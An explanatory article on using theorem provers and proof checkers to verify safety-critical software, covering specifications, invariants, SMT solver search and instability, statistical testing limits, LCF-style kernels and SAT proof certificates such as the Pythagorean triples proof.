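# Theorem provers and proof checkers as controls on safety-critical software

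## What it means to prove that a program is correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description requires. These proofs can have thousands of small steps, too many for people to check reliably, so computers do much of the work. A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs, with or without human guidance. A proof checker, usually a much smaller program, confirms that each step of a finished proof follows the rules of the logic.

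Both tools matter most for safety-critical software, whose failure could kill people or cause great loss. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reported that computers already had safety-critical roles in aircraft, industrial plants, railways, weapons and banking. *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*, by the philosopher Klaus Mainzer, describes two failures. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed patients with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and a software failure destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

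Mainzer calls a program correct if one can verify that it follows a given specification, which is a description of what the program should do. This is the usual technical sense of the word and is narrower than the everyday one. In this sense, a program without a specification is neither correct nor incorrect.

### A dose limiter and its specification

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein. Imagine that one routine in its software receives a requested dose and must never pass on more than a maximum that the pharmacist has set. Real pumps are far more complicated, but this invented routine is enough to show all the parts of a proof. With amounts in whole micrograms, its code could be:

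```
limit(requested, maximum):
    if requested > maximum:
        return maximum
    else:
        return requested
```

And its specification:

```
requires  requested >= 0  and  maximum >= 0
ensures   0 <= result     and  result <= maximum
```

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must and must not do. The "requires" line is the precondition, which must be true when the routine starts. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which must be true when the routine finishes if the precondition held. If another part of the software calls the routine with a maximum of −5 and a request of 10, the result is −5, a dose that would make the pump run backwards. The routine is still correct, because the fault lies in the caller, which broke the precondition.

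Nothing in the two lines fixes how the routine should work. Many different programs satisfy them, including, awkwardly, one that always returns zero.

A proof is a series of steps, each following by a fixed rule, that leads from the precondition and the code to the postcondition. The proof for this routine has two cases. If the request is greater than the maximum, the routine returns the maximum, which is no greater than itself and, by the precondition, not negative. Otherwise, the routine returns the request, which is at most the maximum and, by the precondition, not negative. No other case is possible, so the postcondition holds for every pair of numbers that satisfies the precondition.

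The pump calls this routine over and over for as long as it runs:

```
dose := 0
while the pump is on:
    invariant  0 <= dose  and  dose <= maximum
    deliver(dose)
    dose := limit(read_request(), maximum)
```

The proof has to cover each dose delivered while the loop runs, which requires an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point. Here that point is the top of the loop, just before the pump delivers the dose. A postcondition is of little help because it describes only the state after the loop stops.

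The proof goes by induction. The invariant holds on the first pass, since the dose is zero and the maximum is not negative. If it holds on one pass, it holds on the next, because the new dose comes from the limiter, whose postcondition is the invariant. So it holds on every pass. This argument uses only the limiter's specification, not its code, which is how people can prove things about large programs one piece at a time.

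The argument also depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss: `read_request` never returns a negative number, and the maximum stays fixed. If a nurse lowers the maximum just after the last line of a pass, the pump will deliver one dose that the old maximum allowed and the new one forbids. A tester might never try a change at that moment, but someone writing the proof will notice the assumption at once because they can't prove the step from one pass to the next without it.

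Verification means stating such conditions, proving them and checking the proofs. Strictly, a program is verified only if it has a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification under a stated environment model. The environment model is the formal description of the processor, operating system or physical world that the proof assumes. The limiter is not yet verified by that standard, because only a reader has checked the argument above.

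The idea is about as old as the modern computer. Alan Turing presented it on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, in a paper now held in the Turing Archive (*AMT/B/8*). He compared a program to a long addition, which is much easier to check if the total of each column is written out, because each column can then be checked separately. Assertions attached to points in a program likewise allow its parts to be checked separately. Turing's example computed factorials by repeated addition, and Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has restated it for a modern verification tool with the same "requires", "ensures" and "invariant" clauses as the pump's. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John von Neumann also proved a small program in this way, and Robert Floyd gave the method its general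 form in 1967. Two years later Tony Hoare supplied axioms and rules of inference for it. The basic statement in Hoare's logic is that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. A separate proof is needed to show that Q finishes.

### How much testing would it take?

If the pump stores each amount as a 32-bit number, the limiter has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Four or five well-chosen tests are enough for a routine this simple. An engineer knows this because they have read the code and seen that each branch handles all its inputs the same way, and that reasoning is already most of the proof.

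Nobody can tell that a larger program is correct just by reading it, so the natural fallback is statistics. Engineers run the software under realistic conditions for a long time and infer from how many failures occur, if any, how often it will fail in service. Software does not wear out, and the same input in the same state gives the same result. It still has a failure rate because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and occasionally one triggers a fault that was there from the beginning.

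The difficulty is that the required failure rate is so low. Littlewood and Strigini write that the most often quoted requirement is the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. For a single critical system, this amounts to roughly a one-in-ten chance of any such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so the requirement is less extreme than it looks. The rule formally excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable where engineers quantify every other risk.

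If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers must run the program without a failure for so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ, which is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Ladkin (2015) gives the same rule in general form in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*: showing that the rate is below 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours.

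The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their target was stricter still, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years.

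Much of their paper rules out ways around this. Faster testing helps only when software receives inputs rarely. By their figures, if software receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough, but at one input a minute, a plausible rate for a pump, testing would take 1,900 years. Computers have become much faster since, and the objection is now much weaker for a bare function like the limiter, which has no memory and whose answers a machine can check instantly. It still holds for a complete pump, which has a motor, a clock and a state that depends on everything that has happened since someone switched it on.

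Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging, but the remaining bugs can take too long to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

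Hardware engineers get very low failure rates out of mediocre parts by duplicating them. Three teams could similarly write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the failures are unlikely to be independent, because programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Better programs might fail together less often, but confirming this would require measuring how often they do, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same level of reliability.

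Even the 342,000 years would count only if the test resembled service closely enough. Ladkin insists that the inputs must follow the same distribution in both and that the testers must catch every failure. Ladkin's example of such conditions failing is a moderately critical product whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

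Testing works well for modest reliability targets. Showing with 95% confidence that an emergency shutdown function fails no more than once in a thousand demands takes only about 3,000 failure-free demands, if the conditions hold. Testing cannot establish the last five or six powers of ten that the strictest targets require.

### What a proof gives instead, and on what conditions

The proof that the limiter never allows a dose above the maximum holds for every input, including those that would turn up once in 5,000 years. It required two cases and no test hours. Testers struggle to find rare faults because the inputs that trigger them seldom occur, but a proof does not depend on how often an input occurs and does not estimate a failure rate.

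This holds only if the proof is right and if what it describes matches the real device. Littlewood and Strigini questioned both conditions. People and proof-producing programs make mistakes, and finding that a proof is wrong doesn't show how often the software will fail, which could be almost never or constantly. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. They thought the second condition raised a more fundamental problem, because a proof is always about a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A bridge builder can allow for the gap between model and bridge by making the beams thicker than the model demands, but software has no obvious equivalent. They allowed that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged in 1993 that it did not yet do so for any. The large verified compilers and operating-system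 kernels came more than a decade later.

Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that formal verification is feasible only when engineers design the system for it from the start. The limiter is easy to prove correct because it is short and keeps no history. If the same rule were scattered over forty places in a large program, it might be impossible for any prover to verify.

A proof does not deliver the one-in-a-billion figure either. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that no experiment can show that proved software is ultra-reliable, for the same reason that no experiment can show it of any other software. The case for proof therefore rests on reasoning about what can still go wrong once the code provably meets its specification. This seems better than extrapolating from a few thousand hours without a failure, but it leaves a list of assumptions that nobody has a good way to quantify.

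### Meta-control: judging a program before it runs or while it runs

So far, the people who wanted the proof have also been the ones who wrote the program, but the two can be strangers. Meta-control is the use of one automated system to decide whether to accept the output or behaviour of another. It does not require trusting the person or system that produced what is being examined.

The decision can come before the program runs. If the pump's manufacturer sends out new dosing software, the pump could be designed to install it only if it comes with a proof that a checker inside the pump accepts. An article in ACM Queue proposes a similar rule for AI agents, which would have to supply formal proofs before being allowed to act. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes machine-learning systems that deliver a certificate with each result. The certificate is data that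 lets a simple checker confirm the answer without repeating the work that found it.

The decision can also be made while the program runs. A monitor is a program that watches a running controller and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. Simple run-time checks have a long history. Hoare recalls in *Assertions* that users of an early Algol compiler did not want even the option of removing such checks, because they knew how often the checks failed in production runs.

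A proof completed before the run covers every later run, but finding one may be hopeless for a large program that nobody designed with proof in mind. A monitor requires no proof about the program it checks, but it must detect trouble in time and have a safe alternative action available. The pump can prevent an overdose by delivering the maximum dose and no more, but an aircraft in the middle of a landing has no safe alternative that simple.

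The dose limiter is an example of both. The requested dose could come from a huge body of unproved code or a neural network, and the limiter caps it on every pass, as a monitor would. The limiter is five lines long, and engineers can prove it correct before anyone connects the pump to a patient.

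## How a theorem prover checks a program

A theorem prover works on formulas, so before it can check the dose limiter, another tool has to translate the code and its specification into logical statements called proof obligations. If these statements are all true, the code meets its specification. The tool can generate them automatically, except that someone usually has to supply the loop invariants.

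### From code to proof obligations

Programmers write Hoare's basic statement as a triple, {P} C {R}, with the code C between its precondition P and its postcondition R.

To check a triple, tools usually start from R and work backwards through the code. For each command they compute the weakest precondition (wp), the least demanding condition that guarantees R afterwards. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1975. Three rules cover code without loops:

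```
wp(x := e, R)              =  R, with e written in place of x
wp(S; T, R)                =  wp(S, wp(T, R))
wp(if b then S else T, R)  =  (b implies wp(S, R)) and (not b implies wp(T, R))
```

The assignment rule works backward, from the condition that must hold after an assignment to the condition that must hold before it. If x must be at most 10 after `x := x + 1`, replacing x with x + 1 in the condition x <= 10 gives x + 1 <= 10, so x must be at most 9 beforehand.

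In the limiter, `return maximum` acts as an assignment to `result`. The rule for branches gives one condition per branch, and the precondition has to imply both:

```
requested >= 0 and maximum >= 0
implies
    (requested >  maximum  implies  0 <= maximum   and maximum   <= maximum)
and (requested <= maximum  implies  0 <= requested and requested <= maximum)
```

This is the two-case argument from the pump example, with no code left in it.

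These rules cannot unroll a loop that may run any number of times. The invariant, I, solves this by standing in for all the passes at once. For a loop `while b: S` that starts with P true and should end with R true, there are three obligations:

```
P implies I                  I holds when the loop starts
I and b implies wp(S, I)     every pass preserves I
I and not b implies R        I gives the postcondition when the loop stops
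```

The separate proof that the loop stops needs a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero. (The pump's loop has none and needs none, since it should run for as long as the pump is on.)

### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value:

```
lo := 0
hi := n - 1
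while lo <= hi:
    invariant  0 <= lo  and  hi < n
    mid := (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid] < key:       lo := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  hi := mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The positions in the array run from 0 to n − 1, and reading outside them is an error. The invariant keeps `lo` and `hi` from straying off either end, so `a[mid]` is safe if `mid` lies between them. The assignment rule replaces `mid` by the expression that computes it:

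```
0 <= lo and hi < n and lo <= hi
implies
    lo <= (lo + hi) / 2  and  (lo + hi) / 2 <= hi
```

This is easy to prove for ordinary whole numbers. Since `lo` is at most `hi`, their sum lies between 2·lo and 2·hi, so half of it lies between `lo` and `hi`. Rounding down cannot take the result below `lo`, because `lo` is a whole number.

Many programs, however, store whole numbers as 32-bit signed words, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above that limit wraps around to a negative number. If the obligation is about such words, a solver returns a counterexample, such as lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000. The sum wraps to −794,967,296, half of that is −397,483,648, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position.

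A counterexample of this sort is a state that the invariant permits, but the program may be unable to reach it. No run of this program reaches the state shown, because `mid` is never more than about 1.07 billion until a sum overflows, so `lo` cannot climb to 1.5 billion. An engineer therefore has to work out whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak. Here the code is wrong, because in an array of 2,000,000,001 elements, a search for something in the upper half adds 1,000,000,001 to 2,000,000,000 on its second pass, and the sum overflows.

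*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts the well-known history of the bug. Jon Bentley had proved a binary search correct in the book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it, but it contained this line. Joshua Bloch, who had heard Bentley lecture on how hard binary search is to get right, made the same mistake in the version he wrote for Java's standard library. The bug was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The failure requires an array of roughly a billion elements, which was inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch's post also included a fix for C, which a 2008 update corrected because the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined.

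One repair is to compute `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. Because 0 <= lo <= hi, the difference is between 0 and `hi`, so it fits in a word. Adding half of it to `lo` gives at most `hi`. In the counterexample, the midpoint is 1,750,000,000. The proof uses the condition 0 <= lo, and the repair could fail without it. With lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the subtraction would overflow.

Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. That is sensible advice, but testing also missed the error in this case. Bentley's argument was sound for whole numbers, but it lacked a proof obligation about the numbers the machine actually used.

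### How an SMT solver searches for a proof

Most automatic program verifiers now send their proof obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and the theories are the solver's built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays, machine words and so on.

Such a solver looks for examples, so to prove the obligation, the verifier negates it. The solver then searches for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it establishes that there are none, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the obligation holds in every case.

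For the midpoint with ordinary whole numbers, the negated obligation comes down to five simple statements:

```
A   lo <= hi
B   2*mid <= lo + hi
C   lo + hi <= 2*mid + 1
D   mid < lo
E   mid > hi

Can  A and B and C and (D or E)  be true?
```

Together, B and C imply that `mid` is half the sum, rounded down. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, describes how Z3, a widely used solver, handles a problem of this shape. A core treats each statement as a letter that can be true or false, without interpreting any numbers in it. Separate modules, one for each theory, check whether the core's choices are consistent with each other.

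The core starts by setting A, B and C to true, as the formula requires. It then chooses to set D to true, and the arithmetic module finds a conflict. If `mid` is less than `lo`, then 2·mid + 1 is at most 2·lo − 1, but A makes lo + hi at least 2·lo, which contradicts C. The core records a new clause, "A, C and D are not all true", and backtracks to before it chose D. The new clause forces D to be false, so E must be true. This also fails, because `mid` above `hi` makes 2·mid larger than lo + hi, which contradicts B. The core has no choices left to undo, so it returns "unsatisfiable".

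The learned clause saves little work here, but it saves much more in a problem with thousands of letters, because it rules out every later combination that contains the same clash. For 32-bit words, a solver can also avoid arithmetic by turning each number into 32 true-or-false letters and each addition into the corresponding logic circuit. It then searches for bits that form a counterexample.

Harder obligations contain the words "for every". *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a function that scans a list of numbers and keeps an upper bound on those it has seen. Its invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element before position i. To check that a pass through the loop preserves this, the solver assumes the invariant for i, supposes that it fails for i + 1, and names the position of the failure j₀. Because the invariant covers many positions, the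 solver has to pick out the useful instance, here the one for j₀. Two cases remain. If j₀ comes before i, the old bound already covered it. If j₀ equals i, the function has just compared that element with the bound and raised the bound if necessary. Both cases contradict the supposed failure.

The actual query for this small step is about 6,000 lines long because Verus, the verification tool that generates it, includes definitions of lists and other standard constructs. The solver has to search for the facts that matter, which a person would see at once. In program verification, most of a solver's work is finding the right instances.

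Success rates on finished projects don't measure how often a solver succeeds on the first attempt. Shah and colleagues tested solvers on 4,086 obligations from four finished Verus projects that they had not used to develop their own solver, Sundance. Z3 proved 99.8% of the obligations within a minute each. When the solvers also had to write down their proofs, Z3 managed 97.7%, an established rival called cvc5 95.3%, and Sundance 90.2%. But the projects' developers had used Z3 and would have rewritten anything it could not prove. The results also suggest that programmers gradually fit their code to one solver. On obligations from Dafny, another verification language, Z3 without proofs reached 98.0%, while no other solver got above 74%.

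### Other tools that check programs

An SMT solver is one of several kinds of tool that people call theorem provers or confuse with them. First-order provers such as Vampire, SPASS and E also run automatically. They start from axioms and the negated goal and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. They handle statements about "every" and "some" well, but traditionally have no arithmetic beyond the axioms a user provides.

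In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, a person or an AI system builds the proof and the machine checks each step. This takes more work than an automatic search, but it can handle mathematics that is far too hard for one. The two approaches work well together. Böhme and Nipkow (2010) tested a component of Isabelle in *Sledgehammer* that passes a goal to the automatic provers E, SPASS and Vampire, so that the user can leave the tedious parts to them.

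Model checkers explore the states that a program can reach and look for a bad one. A bounded model checker follows a loop for a fixed number of passes, often by turning them into one large SMT query, and needs no invariant. This is enough for the repaired binary search because each pass at least halves the range, so 31 passes cover every array that a 32-bit program can index. The pump may run for weeks, so no fixed number of passes covers it.

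Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with rough descriptions that are certain to include them. An analyser might record only that `lo` and `hi` each lie between 0 and about 2.1 billion. From these ranges it can warn that `lo + hi` could overflow, without help from the programmer. But it would wrongly give the same warning about the repaired line, because it has not recorded that `lo` is never above `hi`. More detailed descriptions remove this false alarm but take longer to compute.

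### NASA's trial of automatic provers

*Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* (Denney, Fischer and Schumann, 2004) describes an early large test of automatic proof on real proof obligations, carried out at NASA's Ames Research Center. The test used four programs of 431 to 1,157 lines. One came from the attitude control system of the Deep Space One probe, another came from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and the other two analysed Hubble images of planetary nebulae. A code generator wrote all four programs together with their loop invariants, which a person usually has to find.

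They checked five specific properties rather than trying to prove that the programs did everything they should. Two apply to any program: it never reads outside an array, and it never uses a variable before giving it a value. The other three were particular to this software, for instance that certain matrices stay symmetric and that the program uses every sensor reading. Not every property applied to every program, which left 13 combinations of program and property. These produced more than 360 obligations. Simplifying and splitting the obligations in seven ways produced over 25,000 tasks for each prover, with a limit of 60 seconds per task.

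Denney, Fischer and Schumann report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification* that the provers solved only about two-thirds of the tasks without simplification, but that most provers solved almost all of them after aggressive simplification. The difference could be large. In their journal version (2006), six of the seven provers in the main comparison solved between 7% and 23% of the 164 unsimplified obligations about uninitialised variables, and SPASS solved 73%. After simplification there were 582 smaller tasks, and every prover solved at least 95% of them.

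Some of the failures were on problems that look easy to a person. If a matrix is symmetric and a program changes only entries on its diagonal, it stays symmetric. One prover could not show this for a 2×2 matrix with two changes. SPASS proved that case but failed at 3×3, and the actual software had matrices of up to 6×6 with 36 changes. The team wrote special rules for such cases, so the final success rates are for the provers and the rules combined.

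Two of the obligations, one for each spacecraft program, were false because the original specification did not use every element of an initial input. Their proofs correctly failed.

Denney and colleagues also point out that the share of tasks solved makes provers look better than they are. A program is verified to have a property only if the prover establishes every obligation for it, and the few hard tasks were spread fairly evenly over the 13 combinations. When they counted only complete successes, the figures fell and the differences between provers grew. The same caution applies to the 99.8% for Z3, since one missing proof in a thousand still leaves a program unverified.

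### "Unknown" answers and unstable proofs

A solver can return "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown", or it can run out of time. No program can settle every question of this kind, but most failures in practice happen because the solver searched in the wrong places or stopped too soon.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give a small example with a function f:

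```
for every x:  f(x+1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

Taking x to be 0, 1 and 2 shows that f(3) is greater than f(0), and therefore positive, which contradicts the last line. Without the last line, the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever. Solvers prevent this by limiting the depth of such chains. Anything in the original query has depth 0, and each new instance adds to the depth. Rules that tend to produce a lot of useless material add more.

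Now suppose a second rule leads from f(0) straight to f(2) and adds 3 to the depth. The first rule reaches f(2) in two steps, at depth 2. If the depth limit is 3, the solver can go on from there to f(3) and finish the proof. But if it uses the second rule before the first, it may record f(2) at depth 3, stop, and return "unknown". The outcome depends on the order of the search, which can change when a variable is renamed.

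Engineers call this instability. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Mariposa*, using 17,043 obligations that were expected to have proofs, drawn from six verified projects. They made variants of each obligation by shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed, none of which affects its meaning. They counted an obligation as unstable if the solver proved more than a small share of its variants but not nearly all of them, or if the three kinds of change gave different verdicts. With the latest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the obligations were unstable.

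Individual projects differed widely from that average. In Komodo, a security program written in Dafny, 103 of 2,054 obligations (5.0%) were unstable. In vWasm, a compiler, only 4 of 1,755 were unstable, which its developers attributed to extensive manual work on the form of their proofs. All six projects were finished and tidied up, so the rate during development is probably higher. Longer time limits reduced instability only slightly.

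Upgrading the solver often made proofs less stable. Between two releases of Z3, 285 proof obligations went from stable to unstable, and Zhou and colleagues traced two-thirds of them to two small edits that changed how Z3 ordered the parts of "or" statements. Maintainers of verified software would have seen proofs fail even though neither the program nor its specification had changed.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the instability is inherent in the solver's task. The search is hard enough that solvers rely on rules of thumb, which sometimes fail. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of obligations to irrelevant facts in the query, which suggests that verifiers should send fewer facts. In their earlier paper on instability, Cebeci and colleagues argued that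 much of it comes from ordinary engineering faults. They examined 11 unstable cases by hand and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings and three to users' mistaken expectations of how Z3 worked. The sample was small and not chosen systematically, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

Their later work on depth is stronger support. They changed how Z3 counts depth and tested the change on 55 obligations from a set that Zhou and colleagues had selected for persistent instability. Across 5,500 variants, "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so almost a third of the variants still failed. Z3 has included the change since version 5.0.

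Other recent measurements vary with the tool and the kind of problem. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) used the Mariposa test and reported no unstable obligations among 363 from one Verus project and five among 1,472 from another. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran about 60,000 variants of queries, mainly from other sources, including bounded model checkers. Up to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver, and up to 29% of those chosen for difficulty. These percentages are not comparable with Mariposa's because they also count large swings in running time as instability. In some cases the original query took nearly sixteen minutes while a reshuffled version took almost no time.

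An unstable proof is inconvenient but not dangerous, as long as the solver has no bug that makes it wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". Reordering the lines can make the solver fail to prove a true statement, but it cannot make a false one provable. In meta-control, instability can therefore block correct programs. If the pump ran a solver on each new version of its dosing software, it might reject a correct update because the manufacturer had renamed a variable. The manufacturer can avoid this by finding the proof in advance and sending it with the update.

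## Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A pump that receives new software with a proof only has to check the proof. The manufacturer may have searched for weeks and failed many times before finding it, but the pump needs only the finished steps, which a small, fixed program can check.

### A refutation checked by hand

A refutation is a proof that several statements cannot all be true. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is claiming that one exists. Take these three statements:

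```
1   a or b
2   (not a) or b
3   not b
```

A single rule, called resolution, is enough to refute them. When one statement contains a letter and another contains its negation, the rule joins whatever else the two contain into a new statement. This is safe because the letter must be either true or false. If a is false, b must be true for statement 1 to hold. If a is true, b must be true for statement 2 to hold, so b is true in both cases.

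```
4   b               from 1 and 2, on a
5   contradiction   from 3 and 4, on b
```

A checker tests line 4 by looking up lines 1 and 2, confirming that one contains a and the other "not a", crossing those out, and comparing what remains with b. It tests line 5 the same way. Crossing out b and "not b" leaves nothing, and an "or" with no options is false. A program with a few dozen lines of code could check a billion-step refutation this way, without using any information about what the letters stand for.

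Finding the steps requires choosing which pairs of statements to resolve. In this small problem, only three pairs of the original statements can be resolved, and all of them eventually lead to a contradiction. With 10,000 statements, there are about 50 million pairs to consider for the first step alone, and most of the results are useless. Trying every combination of values instead would mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases for a problem with 300 letters. Good solvers avoid nearly all of this work, but nobody can predict how much will remain.

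The checker makes no such choices, so it also escapes the instability that troubles solvers.

No one has proved that finding a proof must be harder than checking one. Whether short proofs are as easy to find as to check is a form of the P versus NP problem, and most experts think they are not. Proof checking would work just as well as a control if proofs turned out to be easy to find, and there would be more proofs to check.

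### Two designs for a trustworthy checker

People who use a proof assistant usually write a script of commands, such as "simplify" or "use induction", and the system works out small steps like those above. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes this script from the proof object, the complete low-level proof.

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer could check it. A proof assistant meets what is now called the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. The assistant may be enormous and full of bugs, as long as it outputs a proof object. Paulson points out that someone who distrusts the proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the rules of the logic.

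Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972), stored its proofs on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and large proofs filled the memory. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes how Milner solved this in the next version, Edinburgh LCF, by having the system carry out each step and keep only the resulting theorem, which left room for the rest of the proof.

The system then needs some other guarantee that a stored theorem really had a proof. Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data, which only a few functions can create. For resolution, they could be:

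```
protected type Theorem
    given(n)           returns statement n of the problem
    resolve(s, t, x)   combines Theorems s and t on letter x, or fails
```

These functions are the kernel. The rest of the program can store theorems and pass them around, but the programming language rejects any code that tries to make one in another way. Someone could add 100,000 lines of badly written search code, and every theorem it produced would still have come from `resolve`. The refutation above becomes a single expression:

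```
resolve(given(3), resolve(given(1), given(2), a), b)
```

Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow Milner's design, while Automath, Rocq and Lean produce proof objects, but the two groups overlap. *The LCF approach to proof* (Harrison, 2005) lists Coq, as Rocq was then called, among the systems that use Milner's idea, since it also has a kernel that determines what counts as a theorem. An LCF-style system can also record its calls to the kernel and write them out as a proof for another program to check.

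For the pump, the important difference is what the manufacturer can send. A theorem inside an LCF system at the factory is no use to a pump that doesn't trust the factory. The pump would need a kernel of its own, and would have to rerun the whole script on it, including any searching that the script does. With a proof object, it needs only the checker. (Kernels of both kinds have had errors, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that stored proofs help to catch them.)

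### Certificates from SAT solvers

A SAT solver handles problems like the one above, in which every variable is either true or false. A solution is its own certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and check that they work. If no solution exists, the certificate has to be a refutation, which is a proof that no values work.

Files that spell out every resolution step are often huge, so many solvers use a more compact format called DRAT. A DRAT file lists the new statements in order and leaves out how they were derived. The checker tests each one by supposing that it is false and following the consequences. To test line 4, it supposes that b is false. Statement 1 then forces a to be true and statement 2 forces a to be false, so the checker accepts b.

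DRAT also allows some statements that do not follow from the earlier ones. For example, a solver dividing objects between two interchangeable groups may add the statement that the first object goes in the left group. This doesn't follow from the problem, because swapping the groups in any solution gives another solution. But for the same reason, the addition leaves at least one solution if there were any. DRAT defines a mechanical test for such additions. It also lets the solver delete statements it no longer needs, which is harmless because removing a requirement cannot create a contradiction.

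A related format, LRAT, adds the missing references, so its entry for b would also name statements 1 and 2. This makes the file larger, but the checker no longer has to search for the relevant statements. As a result, the checker is faster and simple enough for people to prove it correct.

The best-known example of a very large certificate comes from *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016). A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule and colleagues showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

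A computer can check a successful division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving that the first 7,825 numbers cannot be divided successfully means ruling out 2⁷⁸²⁵ divisions, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver found that every successful division up to 7,824 has 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore cannot go in either group. That last step is easy to follow, but almost all of the work lies in proving that every successful division places those four numbers this way.

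The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it only to 14 terabytes, so the team instead published 68 gigabytes of instructions for regenerating it.

Checking took about 16,000 hours of processor time, nearly half the roughly 35,000 hours spent on the search. Most of the search time went into splitting the problem into manageable pieces, and solving those pieces took 13,200 hours, less than the check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which used a formally verified checker, reports a larger difference between solving and checking. Solving the pieces again took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The converted proof was 389 terabytes.

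Checking a proof can take longer than the search that produced it, so the more dependable advantage of checking is that much less has to be right. Heule and colleagues estimated that their search would have taken 300,000 hours without hand-tuning for the problem. Bad tuning would have wasted computer time, but it could not have made a sound checker accept a false result. The checker verifies only the formula it receives, so someone also has to confirm that the formula expresses the original problem. In this case, a 19-line program generated the formula.

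### How long the shortest proof can be

A proof that is easy to check line by line may still be too long. A problem in true-or-false variables can always be settled by going through every combination of values, which limits how long a proof needs to be, but that limit doubles with each extra variable. Some simple facts come close to it. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that if resolution is the only rule, refuting the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs of the same fact that introduce new variables as abbreviations. DRAT permits such abbreviations, and Heule and colleagues note that DRAT is essentially as powerful as resolution with them. The length of a proof therefore depends heavily on which steps the checker accepts.

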